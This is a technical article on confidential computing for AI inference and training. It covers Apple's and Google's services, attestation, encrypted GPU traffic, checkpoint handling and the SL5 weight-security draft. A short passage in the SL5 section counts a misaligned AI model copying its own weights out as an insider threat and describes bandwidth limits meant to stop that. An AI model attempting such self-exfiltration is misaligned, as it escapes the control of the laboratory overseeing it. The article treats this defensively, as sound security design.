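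In November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, which a Google vice-president describes in IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026) as the first cloud TPU with hardware-enforced confidential computing. The system's AMD host processors check each TPU's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. Google says this also protects model weights while they are in use, but according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, it has not published key security details. Google designs the TPU and runs the servers, so a customer would have to trust it in both roles.

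### Apple's software on Google's servers

Apple's arrangement divides the roles that Google combines. Apple provides the service, Google operates the machines, and the user's device decides whether to send a request. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the new servers handle the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning. They use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan chip. NVIDIA identifies the GPUs as its Blackwell generation. The service also continues to run in Apple's own data centres.

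Apple devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports on a June 2026 keynote by Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering. Each Private Cloud Compute (PCC) server presents attestation evidence to the user's device, which can check the server's software measurements against a public log.

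If Google added a memory-copying function to the host kernel, it could approve the new measurement for its own fleet, but an Apple device would reject the server until Apple had approved the measurement too.

The same rule must slow some legitimate repairs. If Google needs to patch a serious flaw in the host software, Apple presumably has to approve the new version before its devices will use the patched servers. Neither company explains how they coordinate this.

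Apple could approve software that copies requests. But if devices accept only software that appears in the public log, Apple would have to publish evidence of having done so. The log is mainly a deterrent, like any tamper-evident log, and someone would still need to examine the program to find the copying code.

### Why Apple checks the host too

Confidential computing is designed for hosts that may be malicious, so in principle a customer needn't care what the host runs. Apple doesn't rely on this. It treats every component, from the firmware to the host's operating system to the application, as something that could expose user data, so it applies its rules on public inspection and administrator access to all of them.

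This helps against attacks like Fabricked, which need malicious software on the host. A device that also checks the host's measurements would reject a server that booted such software. An intruder could still exploit a flaw in approved host software after boot, when the measurements no longer change.

Apple also limits what an intruder could gain inside the confidential virtual machine:

- A separate, confined process reads each incoming request, so a malicious request that exploits this process doesn't immediately reach the rest of the system.
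- The shared inference software restarts often, so a compromised copy doesn't last long.
- A second confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys and takes no outside input, which makes it harder for an intruder to steal the keys and impersonate the server.

Google and Apple wrote open-source host software for these servers to allow inspection of the host, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). Outsiders can search the source code for a function that copies memory, but Patil and Lagar-Cavilla don't mention the reproducible builds that would confirm the servers run this code.

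Krstić's keynote also presented a scale for cloud AI security. Level 0 relies on policies. Level 1 adds auditable, sealed environments with measured boot and tamper-resistant logs. Level 2 adds public verification and prevents the operator from targeting particular users. Level 3 adds defences against side channels and supply-chain tampering. A fleet program uses measured boot, but outsiders can't audit it, so a service that relied on fleet checks alone would probably be at Level 0. The scale is not neutral, because its levels closely follow the features of Apple's own service.

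### A ledger of the hardware

Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. Apple can add entries but can't change old ones without leaving evidence. Such ledgers usually use a hash chain like the one in a TPM's registers.

Microsoft's Project Odyssey uses a similar ledger to record its own hardware, whereas Apple's ledger lets a tenant record the operator's hardware. Such a record could block an attacker who steals an attestation key from a chip bought elsewhere, as in TEE.fail, because the chip wouldn't be on the list. Neither ledger can show that an entry was correct when it was made. Apple doesn't say whether the public will be able to read its ledger, so for now its value as public evidence is uncertain.

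Apple requires software attestation from at least two roots of trust, made by independent vendors, for components that could leak user data if compromised. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) concludes that compromising only one of Intel, NVIDIA or Google isn't enough to break the chain of trust.

That is good protection against an outsider with one stolen key. How well it protects against Google depends on which two vendors vouch for a component, and Apple doesn't name the pairs. If they are Intel and NVIDIA, Google would have to defeat two other companies' chips. If they are Intel and Google, Google already controls one root and has physical access to the Intel chip, the kind of access that TEE.fail and DDRop required.

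### What outsiders can inspect in Apple's service

Apple promises to publish all the binaries that run on the Google servers, and to provide research tools and, through its bug bounty program, access to live servers in a research mode. It made similar commitments for its own data centres, and its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools and documentation it released then. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that an outside researcher received 150,000 dollars for finding a flaw in PCC.

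The evidence for the Google servers is still more limited than for Apple's own. Apple wrote in June 2026 that it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. InfoQ reported in July that an updated PCC Security Guide, Apple's detailed technical description, was due later in the year. Apple also commissions a yearly audit of its controls for setting up PCC servers. The audit by the accounting firm Ernst & Young in Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) covers the year to 30 April 2026, which ended before Apple announced the expansion.

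InfoQ also quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asks what happens if a government orders Google to hand over data in a case where Apple would have refused. If the design works, Google can hand over only ciphertext unless the government also makes it attack its own machines. According to InfoQ, the companies haven't disclosed which regions host the machines, so users can't tell which governments could issue such an order.

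Few Google Cloud customers could build what Apple has built, but some may be able to use an outside verifier. Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* (2026) reports that DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, has announced a service that will independently attest Google Cloud systems. Its usefulness will depend on whether DigiCert examines the evidence itself or signs values that Google supplies.

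### Comparing the services with a fleet program

Protection against physical attacks is the weakest part of both services. Google encrypts memory, limits what attached devices can read, and relies on guards and locked buildings for the rest. Google doesn't make clear whether the encryption includes the TPUs' own memory. Apple's ledger and its second root of trust mainly address tampering before a server enters service. When Apple announced the expansion, it named no defence against Google tampering with a running machine.

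The table describes each service as its designers do.

| | Fleet program alone | Private AI Compute | PCC on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the reference values | The operator | Google, which is also the operator | Apple, for the software its devices will accept |
| Who verifies | The operator | Google's Borg Prime and Keystore; Google says phones will also be able to check the software | The user's device |
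| Who can inspect | The operator and reviewers it hires | Reviewers whom Google admits; the public gets digests and, since September 2026, a record of the server software | Anyone, for the host source code and the binaries Apple has promised to publish; approved researchers, for live servers |
| What the operator would have to do to read the data | Approve software that copies it | Issue a false token to a modified server, at least in the 2025 design | Defeat the hardware protection, or exploit a flaw in software that Apple has approved |
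| Physical threats covered | Altered firmware and many swapped parts | Also stolen memory modules from the AMD servers | Also stolen memory modules, and hardware that isn't in Apple's ledger |
| Physical threats not covered | Reading a running server's memory | Attacks on running chips, which AMD places out of scope | Attacks on running chips, which Intel places out of scope |

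## What a confidential training cluster would still need

Google's Private AI Compute and Apple's Private Cloud Compute load a finished model and leave its weights unchanged. Training rewrites the weights thousands of times, sends the changes between servers and saves copies along the way. A confidential training cluster has more to protect because it must keep the weights unreadable to the operator at every one of these steps. It could reuse much of an ordinary fleet integrity program, but the operator would have to give up sole control of some parts, and some of the hardware isn't ready.

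### What training adds to inference

For inference, a key service can release the weight key when a server starts and do little after that. Training, however, keeps producing new data that must stay secret. After each step, GPUs working on different pieces of data combine their updates. In a large job those updates cross the network, where they need as much protection as the weights.

Checkpoints also complicate key release. The cluster has to encrypt each new checkpoint, and a later set of servers has to be able to decrypt it after a crash. By then the laboratory may have updated a driver, which changes the servers' measurements, so somebody has to approve new reference values during the job.

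Engineers also need to see what a job is doing when it stalls or crashes. They normally log in to a live server and attach a debugger or profiler. Confidential mode rules out the detailed GPU profiler, and Asad and Grunseid had to turn on a GPU debug mode to time individual commands. A cautious laboratory would probably refuse to release keys to a GPU in that mode, so its engineers would have to reproduce some faults on unprotected machines with a less valuable model.

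Researchers need access to the model itself, for example to fine-tune it or study how it works internally. Thiergart and colleagues would put all such work, along with training, inside isolated networks that they call Weight Enclaves. They would ban interactive coding there, so researchers would have to finish, test and sign their code before it could access the weights. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights would run outside the enclaves.

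### Encrypting the traffic between servers

Google already encrypts much of the traffic inside its data centres, using the PSP standard in its network cards or, for some machine learning systems, proprietary mechanisms. Google's own systems presumably manage the keys in both cases, so the encryption protects against someone tapping a cable but not against Google.

A confidential virtual machine therefore has to encrypt its updates itself instead of leaving encryption to the operator's network card. It negotiates the keys with the other virtual machines after checking their attestation evidence.

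This is slow on current hardware. In an ordinary cluster, a GPU and a network card exchange data directly, using a technique called GPUDirect RDMA. According to Asad and Grunseid, NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, and an update has to take a longer route:

1. The GPU encrypts the update and copies it to a buffer in the host's ordinary memory.
2. The guest decrypts it inside its own protected memory.
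3. The guest encrypts it again for the other server and passes it to the network card.
4. The other server repeats these steps in reverse to get the update to its GPU.

The data goes through the slow encrypted channel between the processor and the GPU, which carries at best about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. The software uses about one processor core per GPU for the encryption, and extra threads don't help. When Asad and Grunseid went from 1 thread to 16, transfers to the GPU fell from 10.2 to 5.4 gigabytes per second.

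They didn't measure traffic between servers, but a rough calculation shows how much the detour could slow training. Suppose each GPU sends 20 gigabytes to other servers in every training step, over a network link that carries 50 gigabytes per second. The transfer takes 0.4 seconds directly and 2 seconds by the detour. If the rest of the step takes 10 seconds and the GPU can't calculate while it waits, the step grows from 10.4 to 12 seconds, or about 15 per cent, in addition to the slowdown inside each server.

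A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), could remove the detour by letting the GPU and network card exchange data directly again. It lets a confidential virtual machine take direct control of a device, and hardware encrypts the traffic between them. The servers that Asad and Grunseid tested didn't support it yet. With TDISP, the laboratory would also have to trust the network card, so it would need to check the card's firmware, and its own virtual machine would have to supply the keys for traffic leaving the server.

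### Why exchanging updates costs so much

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, measured training on up to four GPUs in confidential mode. Each GPU held a full copy of the model, worked on its own data and then combined its updates with the others' by a method called ring all-reduce. The GPUs form a ring and divide the update into as many chunks as there are GPUs. First, the chunks travel around the ring while each GPU adds its own numbers to them. Then the finished totals travel around the ring until every GPU has all of them. For N GPUs and an update of G gigabytes:

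steps = 2(N − 1)
data sent by each GPU = 2G(N − 1) / N

If the update is 100 gigabytes, four GPUs need 6 steps and each sends 150 gigabytes. Eight GPUs need 14 steps and each sends 175 gigabytes. The data each GPU sends grows slowly, but the number of steps more than doubles. In confidential mode, the sender has to encrypt its chunk at every step, and the receiver has to decrypt and check it.

On four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average in confidential mode as it did without it. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, slowed the most, taking 41.6 times as long. Training software normally sends updates in many small batches as soon as they are ready, so that the GPUs can keep calculating. In confidential mode, securing all these small messages took more time than sending them early saved. When Lee and colleagues made the batches larger, GPT-2 XL still took 3.03 times as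 long.

Asad and Grunseid reported a far smaller slowdown of 11 to 13 per cent for most training on eight GPUs. The two studies used different software and models and divided the work differently, so it's hard to say how much each factor contributed to the difference.

Asad and Grunseid also found that the slowdown depends on how engineers divide a model between GPUs. One model split its attention calculation, which relates the words of the input to one another, between two GPUs. Its slowdown grew from 9 to 14.5 per cent as the input went from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Another model kept that calculation on a single GPU, and its slowdown shrank from 11 to 2 per cent as the input grew. These were tests of inference, but a training team could also try to divide its model in a way that reduces encrypted traffic.

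Neither study covers training across several servers, so neither can tell a laboratory what a frontier training run would cost.

### What the cluster can take from a fleet program

The operator can keep running the parts of a fleet program whose misuse could at worst keep a good server out of the job and delay the laboratory. The laboratory needs control over any part whose misuse could let in a bad server or give away a key.

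| Part of the fleet program | Who could run it in a confidential cluster | What the operator could do if it had sole control |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware inventory | The operator, with the laboratory keeping its own list of accepted chips | List a chip that it has tampered with |
| Device identity | The chip makers certify each chip, and the operator passes on the certificates | Withhold a certificate |
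| Revocation | Both, each with its own list | Keep using servers with known flaws |
| Recovery and repair | The operator | Keep a server out of service |
| Reference values | The laboratory | Approve software that copies weights |
| Verifier | The laboratory | Pass a server that should fail |
| Weight keys | The laboratory | Decrypt the weights |

The operator can safely repair and reinstall servers because a restarted server gets no weight key until it passes the laboratory's check again. The inventory and revocation rows need two lists, one from the operator and one from the laboratory. The operator knows which card should be in which slot and notices broken parts first, but the laboratory needs its own list so that the operator cannot admit a chip alone.

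The operator should also keep its ordinary fleet check, which can still catch a supplier's firmware implant before the server reaches the laboratory. Apple checks the host software on Google's servers for a similar reason. If the operator owns the model, an outside body has to take part in the last three rows.

### An accelerator that didn't trust its host

One early design gave the laboratory this kind of control over a training job. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023), in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, describe ITX, a set of security features that engineers at Microsoft and the chip company Graphcore built into one of Graphcore's AI chips. A training job works as follows:

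1. The laboratory compiles the whole job into a finished program on its own computers, then encrypts the program and the starting weights. Anyone who supplies training data encrypts it separately.
2. They upload everything to the cloud server. They don't have to trust its processor or software.
3. A security chip on the accelerator's board signs a report that covers the accelerator's settings and the contents of the job.
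4. Each party checks the report and sends its keys, in encrypted form, to the security chip.
5. The accelerator decrypts the program and data as they arrive, trains the model and encrypts each checkpoint before it leaves the chip.

After step 4 the laboratory can go offline. The compiled program fixes every calculation and transfer in advance, so the host can't change their order. On a GPU, by contrast, driver software on the main processor sends commands throughout the job, so NVIDIA's confidential mode must run that software in a protected virtual machine.

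The design also addresses the case of a host that supplies an old checkpoint. It counts how many times the job has restarted and numbers the checkpoints saved since the last restart. If a job crashed after its fortieth checkpoint and the host offered the thirty-fifth, the security chip's report would include the lower number, and the laboratory could refuse to release its keys.

Vaswani and colleagues report an overhead below 5 per cent, based on their largest test, in which training an image-recognition model took 1,123 seconds instead of 1,089. For the smallest model the overhead was 58 per cent, because starting and closing the protected environment takes a fixed time, which is a large share of a short job. It would be a negligible share of a job lasting weeks.

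The prototype used a single accelerator and left the links between accelerators unencrypted, so it avoided the communication that slows down confidential training on several GPUs. Vaswani and colleagues also had not yet built the part that resumes a job from a checkpoint.

### A job on 1,024 servers

Suppose a laboratory rents 1,024 servers with eight GPUs each, 8,192 in all, to train a model with a trillion weights. It builds its own guest image and wants to keep the weights from the operator. The operator can stop or delay the job at every stage, because it controls the power, the network and the storage. The table shows where the operator could do more than stop or delay the job, assuming the hardware isolation works as designed.

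| Stage | Could the operator read the weights? | Could it alter the run? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's fleet check passes 1,024 servers | No | No |
| The servers start the guest image, and the laboratory checks their evidence | No | No, because a changed image fails the check |
| A key service releases the weight keys | Yes, if the operator runs the service | Yes, if the operator runs the service |
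| The guests load the starting weights and training data | No, if the laboratory encrypted the weights | Yes, if the guests can't detect changes to the files |
| The guests exchange updates | Yes, if they leave encryption to the operator's network cards | Yes, under the same condition |
| Engineers monitor and debug the job | Yes, if the operator's administrators can enter the guests or receive memory dumps | Yes, if its administrators can enter the guests |
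| The guests write an encrypted checkpoint | No | Yes, by supplying an old checkpoint at the next restart |

During admission, each server sends one report for the guest and one for each GPU, so the laboratory has to check 9,216 reports before training starts. The servers must also authenticate one another. The laboratory's verifier could give each approved guest a short-lived certificate for this. Google's certificate authority does much the same for machines in its fleet, but here the laboratory would issue the certificates.

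The laboratory can't stop admitting servers once the job starts, because servers break. If each server fails once in 1,000 days on average, a cluster of 1,024 loses about one a day, and a 90-day job needs about 92 replacements. The operator chooses the replacements, so it has another chance each time to insert a server whose chips it has attacked. The laboratory could accept only chips that were on its list at the start, if the list included enough spares to cover the expected failures.

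The laboratory must also plan for a physical attack that defeats the protection on a single server, as DDRop did. If all servers share one checkpoint key, compromising one server gives the operator the entire model, because the operator already stores the encrypted checkpoints. If each server has a key only for its own part, the operator gets about a thousandth of the checkpoint. The laboratory must then keep each server on the same part after a restart, or the operator could collect a different part each time from the same compromised server.

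Restarting from an old checkpoint wastes work, but restarting from a mix of old and new parts could be worse. If the operator returned 1,023 current parts and one from last week, each would decrypt correctly, and the damage to the model might not be obvious. The laboratory can prevent this by recording the digests of all 1,024 parts together and keeping the latest record itself.

Encrypting the checkpoint should take little time compared with exchanging updates. Assuming 12 bytes for each weight, including the extra numbers that training needs to resume, the checkpoint is 12 terabytes. If the GPUs share it evenly, each holds about 1.5 gigabytes and can send it out in less than half a second, even at 3.5 gigabytes per second. The laboratory could also send a copy to its own storage in case the operator deletes the original, which would take 2 hours and 40 minutes at 1.25 gigabytes per second.

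Even when traffic is encrypted, the operator can see which servers exchange data, when, and how much. The operator could use this to learn something about how the laboratory has divided its model among them.

### Encryption across a whole rack

NVIDIA's Rubin generation extends confidential computing from a server to a rack. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, at the CES trade show in 2026. NVIDIA describes the rack as a single trusted execution environment. The rack encrypts the links between GPUs and between GPUs and processors, and it uses TDISP to connect other devices securely. NVIDIA's Vera processor supports confidential computing, unlike its predecessor, Grace.

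This could help a training job by keeping more of its traffic within one protected unit, and TDISP might also remove the detour for traffic that leaves the rack. NVIDIA claims "near-native performance" but gives no measurements of training in confidential mode.

A frontier job on the 8,192 GPUs in the example would fill 114 racks, and the laboratory would need to encrypt the traffic between them with its own keys. TechEDT's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that NVIDIA's DOCA software for these racks can encrypt traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second. DOCA also helps operators keep their tenants' networks apart, so the operator might manage the encryption keys too.

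A Rubin rack also requires trusting a single company, because NVIDIA makes the GPUs, processors and network cards and vouches for all of them. NVIDIA supports offline verification, so a laboratory could run its own verifier, but that verifier would still rely on NVIDIA's signatures and reference values. Meeting Apple's rule of two independent vendors would require a root of trust from another company, such as Google's Titan.

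### What RAND and the SL5 standard ask for

A 2024 report on protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND defines five security levels. The two highest, SL4 and SL5, should withstand highly sophisticated attackers, including nation-states, according to Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. For models that need either level, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing when it is available.

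Thiergart and colleagues have turned the highest level into a draft standard, version 0.1, dated March 2026. They want to stop an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. They also count a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat. Besides the limits on code, the draft makes several demands that would affect a training cluster:

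- The network that contains the Weight Enclaves has no connection to outside networks, and each enclave stays within one building or site.
- Accelerators encrypt all the data they send one another and run only signed code.
- Accelerators can prove their identity and firmware to a remote party without relying on the host.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave.

The last measure, a limit on outgoing bandwidth, works because the weights are much larger than most of what needs to leave the cluster. At 1 megabyte per second, 2 terabytes of weights would take 23 days to get out, and at 10 kilobytes per second more than six years. The draft leaves the exact limit open. A laboratory whose useful output was nearly as large as the model would need a different approach.

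The limit makes it difficult to train one model at several sites. Enclaves can't connect to each other directly, and any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make such training infeasible. They speculate that some reinforcement learning could work with updates exchanged once a day on storage devices carried between sites.

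The draft also identifies gaps in current hardware. It calls for the accelerator to control memory isolation and code checks, but NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a protected virtual machine on the main processor for both. NVIDIA says Rubin joins the processor and the GPUs in one trusted domain, so the processor would still have to be trusted.

Another gap is that approved operations can be dangerous in combination. For example, a compromised host could export the weights by running a legitimate operation that copies data between buffers, then another that exports results to the host. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to have the accelerator's firmware check the order of operations, as in the research design Ascend-CC. This is similar to ITX, which fixed the order when it compiled the job. The other is to fuse operations into larger programs and verify that none of these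 can leak data. The draft leaves open whether either method is practical for training, and whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

*AI Security Priorities* ranks a related idea, a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, eighth in importance. Such a module could address the physical attacks that chip makers leave out of scope, but someone still has to design and build it.

Meeting the SL5 draft wouldn't protect the weights from the laboratory's own management, because the laboratory approves and signs the code, and its chief security officer or site security manager certifies the facility. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Protecting the weights from management would also require an outside verifier or key holder.

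The task force behind the draft wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the project's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, states that current best practice at frontier laboratories falls short of this level. On the default path, the institute expects AI to reach the thresholds for automating AI research before laboratories reach SL5. New accelerator features take years to develop, so laboratories would have to request them from chip makers well in advance.

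### Announcements so far

The clearest public commitments are to confidential inference. The paper *OTRO* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google are building production systems for it. NVIDIA says companies can train models securely on Rubin racks, and TechEDT names eleven cloud companies that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI.

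Neither NVIDIA nor TechEDT identifies a frontier model that anyone has trained this way. A cloud company might adopt the technology only for inference or on a small part of its fleet. It is unclear whether any laboratory has done confidential training at frontier scale, since one could do so without announcing it. To judge a company's claim to have done it, outsiders would need to know who approved the reference values, who held the weight keys and who controlled the encryption between servers.
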